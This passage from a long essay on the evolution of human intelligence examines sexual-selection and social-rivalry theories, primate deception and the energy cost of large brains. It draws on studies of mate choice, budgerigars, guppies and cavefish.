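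The choosers' own judgement can also produce the value of *b*. Suppose they give a benefit of 4 for each unit of quality they think a partner has, and they estimate quality as half the display. Each unit of display then brings a benefit of 2, which is exactly the reward that makes halving the correct estimate. This calculation doesn't depend on the display's practical usefulness, so a display can grow large without helping survival.

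Miller thinks the brain suits this role because its growth depends on about half of our genes. A harmful mutation in any of them could affect how well it works, so a person's conversation might reveal more about their genes than a feature that depends on only a few. New mutations keep arising for selection to remove, and Miller cites an estimate of at least 1.6 harmful ones per person in each generation. He also says that intelligence probably reveals quality directly, because people can't fake it, while art, music and humour are displays that use up resources, of the kind Zahavi described.

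This account predicts that intelligent people also tend to be healthier and carry fewer harmful mutations. Fisher's does not, because a runaway requires only that intelligent people be attractive. Miller's book assumed that one general factor of quality underlies both health and intelligence, and he acknowledged that researchers had not yet demonstrated it.

### Why the sexes are so alike

Men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger than women's after allowing for body size, and Miller finds no difference in the general ability that intelligence tests measure. He explains this similarity by arguing that men and women are both choosy about mates, at least long-term ones.

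Suppose three men and three women each want the best partner available. The best man and the best woman pair up, because neither can do better. The second-best pair up next, which leaves the other two for each other. Anyone who moves up a place gets a better partner, so both sexes benefit from displaying. Miller argues that this works even if everyone marries once for life. But displaying then brings a better partner rather than many partners, so selection should be weaker than it is on peacocks. Miller considered better models of mutual choice a high priority.

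Women share most of their genes with men, so they would have become more intelligent even if only women had been choosing mates. But peahens share most of their genes with peacocks and still have short tails, which suggests that selection can eventually make the sexes differ when a trait burdens one of them. One would also expect men and women to be equally intelligent if both needed intelligence to find food or bring up children. Mutual choice therefore removes an objection to Miller's theory but gives no reason to prefer it.

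### Whether people find intelligence attractive

If mate choice made people intelligent, some preference for intelligence should remain. In surveys people rank intelligence among the most desirable qualities in a partner, but they may not choose the way they say they do. Fugère (2025) proposes that looks drive women's choices, and those of their parents, more than either group realises.

Prokosch et al. (2009), in *Intelligence and mate choice*, showed 204 women videos of 15 men who had taken a standard intelligence test. The men read news headlines aloud, answered a question about discovering life on Mars, and threw and caught a frisbee (Dolan 2026, *What is sapiosexuality?*). Men with higher scores and men whom the women rated as creative appealed more to them, both for a brief affair and for a long relationship, though looks mattered most.

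Fifteen men is a very small sample for this question, however many women rate them, because the differences in intelligence are between the men. One handsome man with a high score could change the result.

Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, gave 88 men eight mental tests. They photographed each man, then filmed him saying vowels, reading difficult headlines and trying to make the experimenter laugh. Some of the 179 women rated how appealing each man was as they saw more of this material. If intelligence attracts, the brighter men's ratings should have risen most after the headlines and the jokes. They didn't, and the brighter men were rated slightly less appealing overall. Women judging intelligence did better than chance, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the test scores, where 0 means no connection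 and 1 a perfect one.

The same paper reports 125 speed-dating sessions with 763 students in Australia. Each date lasted three minutes, and the students took a vocabulary test afterwards. People liked partners who seemed intelligent or funny, but the vocabulary scores did not predict who was appealing or who seemed funny, although earlier studies had connected intelligence with humour in written tasks. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a similar result from Gabriela Hofer of the University of Graz, whose participants also met in person and for whom a partner's apparent intelligence mattered more than actual intelligence.

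Driebe and colleagues conclude that intelligence is probably not an attractive sign of good genes. They reason that such a preference should affect even a first meeting, since people can already detect intelligence then. But the participants in their speed dates detected it only faintly. A given step up in vocabulary score raised the rating of a person's intelligence by 0.08, and each point of rated intelligence went with 0.30 more appeal. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain in appeal of about 0.02, which is too small for the study to distinguish from zero. The dates also lasted only three minutes, far less than the months of conversation that Miller has in mind. The results do rule out a strong effect of intelligence on attraction at a first meeting, and the researchers call for studies that follow couples for longer.

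A prediction about the menstrual cycle has done worse. If women value intelligence in men for the genes it would give their children, they should value it most when they are likely to conceive, especially in a short-term partner. In 2006 Martie Haselton and Miller reported such a shift towards creative men. Prokosch et al. found no such shift, and Steven Gangestad and colleagues found none for intelligence in 2007 or 2010.

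It is also unclear how much intelligence people want in a partner. Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi (2018), in *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence*, asked 383 people to rate imaginary partners at different levels. Appeal was highest at the 90th percentile, an IQ of about 120, and Dolan reports that it dropped slightly for partners brighter than 99 per cent of people. The effect on evolution depends on whether people want someone brighter than nine in ten of those around them or someone with a fixed level of ability. The first preference would keep favouring higher intelligence as the population improved, while the second would stop doing so once most people reached that level.

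Dolan also describes a study in which people disliked the idea of a partner less intelligent than themselves but were no keener on a more intelligent partner than on an equal. Even this preference could favour intelligence, because someone at the 90th percentile would be acceptable to nine people in ten, and someone at the 30th to only three in ten.

A study of about 10,000 people in Wisconsin, reported by PsyPost (2018), found that more attractive women tended to have more intelligent husbands. This is consistent with intelligence making men more desirable as husbands, but intelligent men also earn more, and women may value the income.

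### Budgerigars and puzzle boxes

Experiments on animals can test whether females respond to clever behaviour itself. Jiani Chen, Carel ten Cate and colleagues published one on budgerigars, small Australian parrots, in *Science* in January 2019. Leiden University's *Female budgerigars like smart males* (2019) explains that each female could first spend time near either of two males. The researchers then trained the male she liked less to open two puzzle boxes containing food, and she watched him succeed while her favourite failed. When the researchers tested her again, she spent more time than before with the successful male.

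According to Smithsonian magazine, this part of the experiment used 18 males and 9 females, with 16 males and 8 females in a control group. Females in the control group saw the less preferred male eat from an ordinary dish and did not change their preference. Females that watched other females open the boxes did not change theirs either, so the effect seems to be sexual. Ten Cate said the study does not prove that people choose partners for their mental skills, and shows only that such a mechanism exists in animals.

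Camacho-Alpízar, Griffin and Guillette, in *Are cognitive abilities under selection by female choice?*, doubt even that. In many species, persistence and a variety of movements predict success with such boxes better than learning speed does. The females had tried the boxes for five minutes and failed, so they may simply have preferred males that could get food the females couldn't.

A female may also spend time near a male without having chicks with him. Medina-García and Wright (2021), in *An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance*, gave 30 male budgerigars four tasks, including a puzzle and a memory test, and put them in groups with half as many females. The 12 males that found partners had scored no better overall than the 18 that did not. But when 45 birds then bred together for six months, males with higher combined scores fathered more young,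 and two-thirds of the chicks whose father the researchers could identify came from matings outside the pair. Medina-García and Wright see this as evidence of female choice, but acknowledge that clever males may also have been better at getting past a rival. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Intelligence and number of children

Sexual selection requires that attractive people leave more descendants. *A systematic review of the state of literature* (2018), by Reeve and colleagues, combined 17 data sets and found that more intelligent people had slightly fewer children, with a correlation of −0.11. The negative correlation was stronger in women and grew during the twentieth century.

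Records covering most of the male population in Norway and Sweden show the opposite for men. In *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023), Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981, most of whom had taken an army test at about 18. High scorers became fathers later but ended up with more children. In *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, Kolk and Barclay compared brothers among 779,146 men. Relative to men with an IQ of 100, those in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children and those in the highest only 0.14 more.

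The difference is therefore mostly at the bottom of the scale, where many men have no children. Kolk and Barclay suggest that some of these men fail to find a partner, and also mention poor health. If mates are responsible, they are mainly rejecting men with very low scores, which is a weaker preference than one for ever greater intellect. Norway tested few women, and contraception has broken the link between attractiveness and number of children, so neither study is strong evidence about foragers. The mixed results neither support Miller's theory nor give good grounds for rejecting it.

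### Mathematics as a display

A courtship display works only if the chooser can judge it. Anyone can hear that a singer is in tune, and people laugh at jokes they could never have invented. But a proof impresses only someone who can follow it, and to everyone else a correct proof and a confident mistake look the same. Foragers also had no proofs to show, so they can't have chosen mates for their skill in proof.

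People could have shown off other kinds of reasoning. An answer is often easier to recognise than to find, as with a riddle. The Yanomamö who watched a man measure a burrow with a vine could see that he was clever when they reached the armadillo. A preference for people who solve such problems would favour reasoning that gets visible results, but it would not especially favour reasoning that is right about every possible case.

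Miller says that his theory best explains behaviour that is most common among young adults, takes energy, time and skill, and is something people say they find attractive. Mathematics takes time and skill, but people do much of it silently and alone, and few would call it attractive. The most plausible version of his reply is that courtship favoured general intelligence, which people displayed in conversation, and that the capacity for mathematics came with it as a by-product. Miller grants that talk also had other benefits, such as teaching children and making friends.

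Unlike a mathematical proof, a story told in conversation can succeed whether or not it is true, because it only has to charm the listener. Miller says mate choice may favour minds that invent attractive fantasies. His example is the Mormon leader Brigham Young, whose religious visions showed imagination and helped him attract 27 wives. Courtship of this kind could explain why people enjoy playing with abstract ideas, but it gives them little reason to check whether the ideas are correct.

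## The reply that social rivalry kept raising the standard

Several theorists have argued that people became intelligent mainly by dealing with other people, who could help, rob or deceive them. Someone who suspects a cheat has more reason to check a story than someone who is charmed by it. If these theorists are right, Wallace was wrong to measure the forager's mind against the demands of getting food, because the hardest demands came from other people, who were becoming cleverer too.

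### Chess with other monkeys

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the British psychologist Humphrey accepted Wallace's rule that selection builds no more than an animal needs, but thought that apes, like people, seemed to break it. He illustrated the rule with a story about Henry Ford, whose inspectors searched scrapyards for Model T parts that never failed. They found that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered worse ones. Apes seemed to break the rule because they solve problems by reasoning in laboratories, yet Humphrey knew of no wild ape that needed to. He had watched gorillas for two months, and they did little but eat, sleep and play.

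Humphrey doubted that practical tasks could explain such ability, because most of them test knowledge. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania push probes into mounds to fish for termites. A researcher who tried this could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it, and had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. There is also a limit to how well anyone can do at a practical task. Humphrey remarked that even Einstein could not score more than 100 per cent at O-level, the exam that English pupils then took at about sixteen.

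Humphrey underrated foragers. He had never heard of a Bushman using his full powers of inference on a practical problem, but Kalahari trackers do this when they work out where an antelope has gone. His point about the ceiling still holds, because a hunter who already finds every kudu he follows gains nothing from understanding kudu better.

He thought of his alternative while watching a colleague's monkeys, which lived in groups of eight or nine in large, almost empty cages. They had nothing to explore, but they had each other to interact with. He noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents play-fighting, and a female trying to sidle up to a male who was grooming another female.

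Humphrey compared social life to chess. A rival changes her plans when she sees what someone is planning, whereas termites don't change their habits to defeat a better probe. To look ahead, a player has to consider each of the rival's possible replies, then each possible answer to them. If both sides have three options at every turn, one exchange can go 9 ways, two can go 81 and three can go 729.

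The opponents in this game also belong to the same breeding population. If outwitting them leads to more offspring, cleverness spreads, and the next generation faces cleverer opponents. Similarly, a chess program that trains against copies of itself faces stronger opponents as it improves. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". He expected it to stop when settling a social argument took more time than the animals could spare.

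### Machiavellian apes and hostile humans

In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, two psychologists at the University of St Andrews, reprinted Humphrey's paper in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Byrne (2018) credits the primatologist Frans de Waal with first noticing how well Machiavelli's maxims describe the manoeuvres of other primates.

Much of the book's evidence concerned deception. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, asked field researchers for cases in which an animal misled a familiar companion by using an honest act from its normal behaviour in a different context. In a well-known case, a young baboon screamed as if an adult female had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food the female had been digging up.

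The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli* quotes de Waal's objection that the term "Machiavellian intelligence" leaves out making peace and exchanging favours, which also take a great deal of intelligence.

The American zoologist Richard Alexander tried to explain why rivalry would have affected humans more than other animals. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (Flinn, Geary and Ward, 2005) develops his theory that humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Tools, weapons and eventually fire protected human ancestors from predators and hunger, so the number of children a person raised came to depend more on dealings with other people. Flinn and colleagues call this condition ecological dominance. It requires more than freedom from predators, since a lion may still fail to raise cubs when food is short.

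Alexander also emphasised that people compete in coalitions. Extra hunters soon add little to each person's share of meat, which limits the size of a hunting party, but extra allies stay useful in a conflict because the smaller side can always look for more. Managing a larger alliance takes more skill at judging who will stay loyal.

### Why a lead keeps its value

A small model shows how rivalry differs from a practical task. Let *x* be a person's intellect, and suppose the brain that supports it reduces fitness by *x*²/2, so that each further increase in intellect reduces fitness by more than the last.

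Suppose that intellect serves a fixed task, such as finding food, and that an amount *x* of intellect gives a benefit of 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The first unit of intellect adds about 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09, because each leaves less room for improvement. As intellect increases, its benefit grows at the rate *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> and its harm to fitness grows at the rate *x*. These rates are equal when *x* is about 0.57, and selection stops increasing intellect at that point.

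Suppose that intellect helps only in comparison with rivals. If *r* is the average intellect of everyone else and each unit of lead adds *b* to fitness, the fitness of a person with intellect *x* changes by *b*(*x* − *r*) − *x*²/2. A slight increase in *x* adds benefit at the rate *b*, however clever the rivals are, so selection keeps raising intellect until *x* = *b*. With *b* = 3, someone half a unit cleverer than everyone else fares as follows.

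| Everyone else's intellect | Their change in fitness | Change for a person half a unit cleverer | Advantage of being cleverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −4.625 | −0.125 |

The cleverer person does better than the rest at every level shown until the population reaches 3. At that level, nobody is ahead, and everyone loses 4.5 for the brain. They would all be better off with no intellect at all, but nobody gains by giving it up alone. Someone who dropped to 2 while the rest stayed at 3 would lose 3 for being behind and 2 for the brain, a total of 5.

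Making a lead ten times as valuable also raises the best level of intellect tenfold, whereas making the fixed task ten times as valuable raises it only from 0.57 to about 1.75.

This reply answers Wallace without breaking his rule that selection favors only what is useful at the time. Each increase in intellect is useful when it appears, yet the population ends up with far more than it needs to get food. The excess would look like a surplus to someone who studied only the hunting.

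The result depends on *b* staying constant, and it might not. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so extra intelligence gives neither an advantage. For rivalry to keep raising intelligence, contests must be more like chess, in which a better player can still beat a good one. The model would also work if *x* stood for muscle, and many animals settle their rivalries by force. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, a recent extension of Alexander's theory, suggests that contests of wits among males matter most when the males are evenly matched physically.

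### A simulated race for mates

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) tested whether such a race could start from nothing and proceed fast enough. They simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates using tactics they have invented or learned from others. Two inherited traits evolve. Learning ability controls how quickly a male picks up a tactic, and cerebral capacity controls how many he can hold. Higher values of either trait reduce a child's chance of surviving, which represents the disadvantage of a large brain.

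Each tactic has a strength, and stronger ones tend to be harder to learn. When two males compete, tactics that both know cancel out, so only the difference between their total strengths matters, as in the small model. At the settings Gavrilets and Vose used, a male whose total is one unit higher than his rival's wins about 62 per cent of contests, whether the totals are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. In their standard case, a male who wins that share of his contests can expect about twice as many mates as an average male.

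In the simulation, nothing happens at first, because learning ability is useless to a male who cannot store what he learns, and storage is useless to one who cannot learn. Each is a disadvantage without the other, so selection removes it. After 5,000 to 25,000 generations, chance mutations produce both together for long enough to be useful. Brain size and the number of tactics then increase rapidly for another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, until their biological burden limits further growth. Gavrilets and Vose estimate that significant cognitive abilities take 10,000 to 20,000 generations to evolve, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation.

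They ran the simulation 40 times for each of 243 combinations of settings, so the result does not depend on a single run. But they set only a mild penalty for large brains. By their formula, even the largest brain the program allowed would reduce a child's chance of surviving by only about 22 per cent, and cerebral capacity kept rising until it came close to that maximum. The simulation therefore shows that a race can start and move quickly, but it is poor evidence about where a real one would stop.

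The simulation also fits badly with abstract reasoning because its tactics became simpler as brains grew. Easy tactics spread from one male to another faster than powerful but difficult ones, so selection favoured brains with room for many simple tactics. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, argue that the simulation supports a different theory, in which a growing stock of useful knowledge favoured brains that were better at learning from others. That reading is fair, since males copy most of the tactics they win with.

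### Cooperation as a contest

Rivals can also gain by working together. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated 50 players that repeatedly decided whether to cooperate or defect. Each player was a small artificial neural network, a set of connected units that turned the results of the last round into a decision. A network could have up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory, and every extra unit reduced its fitness. Networks without these units repeated their first move for ever.

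In one of the two games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 6 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player 1. Defecting earns more in any single round, but over many rounds a player can do better by remembering what the opponent did. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 each and two constant defectors earn 20 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 25 and the tit-for-tat player 19, so remembering loses little against a defector and gains much with another tit-for-tat player.

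Over 50,000 generations, some networks evolved to behave roughly like tit-for-tat. Others forgave one defection, or cooperated at first and then began to cheat. Selection for extra units was strongest while cooperation was spreading. In the game where two players share the benefits of a joint task, this selection also grew stronger as more players adjusted to their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did so only when at least half of all moves were cooperative.

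These populations did go back, although Humphrey had written of his ratchet that "there can be no going back". Once most players cooperated, those who always cooperated could spread because they avoided the fitness penalty of having a memory. Cheats then exploited them, cooperation collapsed and the cycle began again. A race of this kind needs both cooperation and cheating to continue. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* draws a parallel with the theory of animal signals, in which dishonest signals can exist only where there are honest ones.

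Dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, suggest that cooperation evolved first, among relatives, and that better cognition then raised the returns from it. This could explain how cooperation survived the move to larger groups of unrelated people.

### From outwitting people to mathematics

Someone who wonders what his brother-in-law will do if he keeps the meat is reasoning about a situation that may never arise, and mathematicians also reason about imagined cases. Flinn and colleagues argue that rivalry favoured general abilities for reasoning about such cases, because no two social situations are the same and a stock of fixed responses could not cover them all. They emphasise working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, and the ability to imagine how events might unfold. They note that people can use the same systems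 to learn reading and writing. If so, mathematics could be a by-product of rivalry too.

They concede that hunting might explain working memory as well. Geary (2015), in *Social competition and the evolution of fluid intelligence*, says that theories stressing climate, food or social life all involve coping with novelty and change. That makes it hard to tell from the ability alone which of the three produced it.

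Rivalry also favours people who can think about what others are thinking. A woman hiding food from her sister may need to realise that her sister thinks the food is in the hut. Mathematical expressions can be nested in a similar way, with one pair of brackets inside another. Baimel and colleagues describe a race in which selection favours whoever can reason one step farther than others.

A game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995 shows that such a race rewards staying a step or so ahead of the others. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If a player expects the others to average 50, she picks 33. If she expects them all to think of that, she picks 22, and anyone who follows the reasoning to its end picks 0. When people first played the game, the average was about 37, so the winning number was about 24. A player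 who picked 22 would have beaten one who reasoned all the way to 0.

Argument is closer to proof, because careful listeners force speakers to find better arguments, much as sceptical colleagues force mathematicians to close gaps. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge other people's arguments. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone solved a difficult logic puzzle, compared with about three-quarters of the groups that discussed it. Even so, a man accused of hoarding meat needs only to convince his audience, whether or not he is innocent, and the audience, like a hunter, cares about a single case rather than a general rule.

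Humphrey believed that social intelligence had produced science and philosophy but was poorly suited to impersonal problems. Pressure may change how a person behaves, but it has no effect on numbers. He thought that a gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is treating the roulette wheel like a person who might be won over by persistence. He also cited an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people had to discover a rule about numbers and tended to substitute one of their own.

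The experiment has a simpler explanation. In its best-known form, people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule and then propose other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers must go up in twos, but any increasing numbers fit. They test sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules, so they never discover their mistake. They could make this mistake without thinking of the problem as a person. Humphrey is still right that social skill doesn't guarantee skill with numbers.

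Some theoretical work supports the idea that social skills could spread to practical tasks. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled groups that faced natural challenges or competed with each other. In the model, the ability to collaborate was more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, and people could then use and improve it in dealing with nature. Joint hunting is a plausible example, but it is very different from mathematics.

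Children may use their understanding of other minds mainly to learn. Baimel and colleagues had 280 children in Vancouver, aged three to seven, watch two adults play a game with four stickers. One adult performed some pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, then divided the stickers between two baskets, and the other adult chose a basket. Each child then took over from the first adult and played four rounds against the second. The children could have used their opponent's earlier choices to win more stickers, but they mostly copied what they had seen, even though this sometimes earned them fewer. Those who were better at judging what others think copied fewer of the pointless actions, but were no better at exploiting the opponent.

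Copying is a sensible way to start any unfamiliar game, and young children in one city are weak evidence about what adults competed over in the distant past. But the finding bears on Wallace's problem, because foragers passed on the ability to learn mathematics from a teacher. Being able to work out what a teacher means would help a child learn calculus more than skill at deceiving the teacher would.

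### Why other apes did not follow

Chimpanzees also form alliances, compete for rank and deceive one another, so these theories have to explain why their brains did not grow as ours did. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* compares records of deception across species, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each one. Baboons and especially chimpanzees deceived unusually often, while the records included no examples from lemurs and their relatives. The records that suggest an animal was thinking about another's intentions come mainly from great apes.

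Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the race did not start in chimpanzees. In the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose, the race starts only when rare mutations coincide, and the wait varied by thousands of generations between runs. But the chimpanzee and human lines separated at least 6.5 million years ago, which is about 260,000 generations at 25 years each, or ten times the longest of the typical waits. Gavrilets and Vose say that they did not aim to explain why the explosion happened only in humans.

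Flinn and colleagues answer that other species meet outside limits sooner. The colourful tails of male guppies, for example, attract predators as well as mates. They argue that human ancestors escaped many such limits through ecological dominance. This is hard to test, because the term means that selection by one's own species outweighs selection by everything else, which is close to what the theory is meant to establish. A test needs independent signs of dominance, such as tools, diet or spread into new habitats.

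*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* suggests that the difference lay in how groups mixed. Foragers can move between camps and stay with relatives on either side of the family, while chimpanzees do not tolerate their neighbours in this way. A forager therefore had more possible allies to judge, and new ideas and tactics could spread further. Baimel and colleagues also mention the suggestion that other human groups became as dangerous as predators. But chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, so this danger can't fully explain the difference.

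Humphrey's own explanation was that socialising takes time away from getting food, so an animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as efficient at getting food in the afternoon. He suspected that the chimpanzees at Gombe gained little overall from their superior techniques because socialising used up the gains. In a year of poor harvest they became much less sociable. On the savannah, he argued, technical knowledge brought greater gains, so human ancestors could support long childhoods and the complicated societies that went with them. If he was right, rivalry could keep raising the standard only because better ways of getting food left enough time for it.

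## Whether unused capacity could survive its cost

Difficult prey, choosy mates and clever rivals could each explain why a large brain was worth the energy it used. Accounts that treat mathematics as a by-product still have to answer the objection that foragers sometimes went hungry, so selection should have removed any part of the brain that used energy without helping them, long before schools existed.

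### How much energy a brain uses

An adult human's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses a fifth of its resting energy. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, put the brain's share of resting energy at 2 to 4 per cent for most mammals, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives about 8 per cent for monkeys and apes.

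Children's brains use a far larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined scans of how fast brain tissue takes up glucose with scans of brain volume, and estimated that the brain accounts for 52.5 per cent of resting energy in newborn boys and 59.8 per cent in newborn girls. The share peaks at about 66 per cent at the age of four or five, when the brain uses about 43 per cent of all the energy a child needs in a day. Compared with an adult's, a gram of cortex takes up about 30 per cent less glucose in a newborn and about twice as much in early childhood, when connections between nerve cells are densest. An older estimate put the peak at birth because it assumed that a gram of brain uses the same energy at every age.

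The glucose scans came from only 29 children and 7 adults. Because the scans involve radiation, the study used children whom doctors had referred for medical reasons. Still, Kuzawa and Blair report that later work on blood flow gave a similar curve.

Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children gain weight most slowly at the age when the brain uses its largest share of the body's energy, and that growth speeds up again as that share falls. These opposite trends in the averages are what one would expect if the brain and the growing body compete for the same food, though they don't prove that the brain slows growth. A child who grows slowly stays small and dependent for longer, so the brain's energy needs also burden the parents.

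A large brain has drawbacks besides its energy use. A newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and obstructed labour can kill mother and child where no surgeon is available. A heavy head is also more vulnerable in a fall. Because the brain stores little fuel, a person passes out within about ten seconds if its blood supply is cut off.

### The smaller gut

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler asked how human ancestors had met the energy needs of such a large brain. Humans seemed to use no more energy at rest than other mammals of their size, so Aiello and Wheeler looked for another organ that had shrunk. The human heart, liver and kidneys are about as large as expected, but the gut is about 800 grams lighter than in a typical primate of human weight, and the brain is about 850 grams heavier. They calculated that the energy saved on the gut almost exactly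 matches the extra energy the brain uses. A gut can be smaller if food is easier to digest, so they proposed that richer food, such as meat, had made this change possible. They called this the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts that other animals with large brains for their size should have small guts. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 2011 on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They left fat out of each animal's body weight, since fat adds weight but uses little energy. Species with larger brains had less body fat, but their guts and other energy-intensive organs were no smaller.

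Other tests have given mixed results. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* notes that bats with larger brains have smaller testes, but that mammals in general show no such pattern. It also reports that two kinds of rodent, one American and one African, have smaller brains high in the mountains than lower down, as expected where oxygen and food are harder to get. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* lists studies that looked for a trade-off between the brain and the liver or muscle.

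Navarrete's result seriously weakens the idea that the gut in particular made room for the brain, but the brain still uses just as much energy. Aiello and Wheeler's starting point may also have been wrong, because in 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that humans burn about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after allowing for body size. If those figures are right, people partly solved the problem by eating more, which meant that foragers had to find more food.

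### Breeding animals for better brains

Breeding experiments can show what happens within one species when its brain grows, which comparisons between species can't. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues published one on guppies in 2013. Nobody can weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the young of parents whose brains were unusually large, or unusually small, for their body length. They kept three large-brained and three small-brained lines, each starting with 75 pairs.

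After two generations, brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines of fish. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four for a food reward. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, about a fifth smaller in males, and produced nearly a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, then checked whether the large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better. The fish did neither, and the young females grew more slowly. The extra brain tissue also brought a benefit. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports an experiment in which researchers put both kinds of guppy into artificial streams with a predatory fish for five months.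 Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent better than small-brained ones, while males survived equally well with either brain size.

The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler would have predicted, but mammals in general show no such trade-off. This may be because two generations of breeding can only use differences already present in the population, whereas over millions of years a species may evolve other ways to save energy or get more food.

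Being better at learning can be a disadvantage, even apart from brain size. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies on which to lay eggs, one bitter with quinine. Some hours later the flies chose again, with no quinine in either jelly, and the researchers bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The flies' descendants became better at learning. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from these lines did worse than others when they had to compete for scarce food. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they would ever use the ability. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes the reverse experiment, in which flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations had become worse at learning.

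Some costs are too small to measure directly. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as other wasps, laid as many eggs and stored as much fat. But when the researchers relaxed or stopped selection for the ability, it gradually fell back to the ordinary level, and it fell faster in the lines where they stopped selection altogether. They took this as a sign of a small cost they had not detected.

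### Eyes in the dark

Blind cave animals are the classic case of an unused organ that disappeared. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, live in caves and have no eyes. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, measured how much energy the river fish use for their eyes and the part of the brain that handles sight. Vision took 15 per cent of resting energy in a one-gram fish and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, reported that cavefish save a separate 27 per cent by not speeding up their metabolism every day the way river fish do.

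Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, give reasons to be cautious about the claim that selection removed the eyes of cavefish to save energy. Cavefish embryos still begin to build eyes, which then degenerate, so any saving comes from not maintaining them. Few researchers have measured how much food the caves contain, and Charles Breder, who knew the caves well, doubted that the fish were short of it. A gene that shrinks the eyes when it is more active also increases the number of taste buds and the size of the jaw. Selection may therefore have favoured fish that fed better in the dark, with blindness as a by-product.

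Eyes can also decay without any selection against them. A mutation that damages an eye seriously harms a river fish but makes no difference to a fish in total darkness, so such mutations accumulate in the dark. Culver and colleagues think both processes contributed. They report that a gene for blindness had to raise fitness by about 1 per cent for selection to make blindness nearly universal while sighted fish kept swimming in from the river. The energy figures make an advantage of that size plausible, at least for young fish.

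Mutation would also threaten a mathematical faculty that had genes of its own. Suppose each copy of a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking per generation, the rate some researchers have assumed for cavefish. Over 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, roughly one copy in nine would break if nothing removed the broken ones. The rate for human genes is probably lower. Mutation alone would therefore have damaged an unused faculty without destroying it, but selection against its energy use might have eliminated it.

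### What one per cent of idle tissue would cost

An adult's brain uses 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. If 1 per cent more brain tissue uses 1 per cent more energy, the body's resting use rises by 0.2 per cent. For someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 3 kilocalories, less than a gram of sugar provides.

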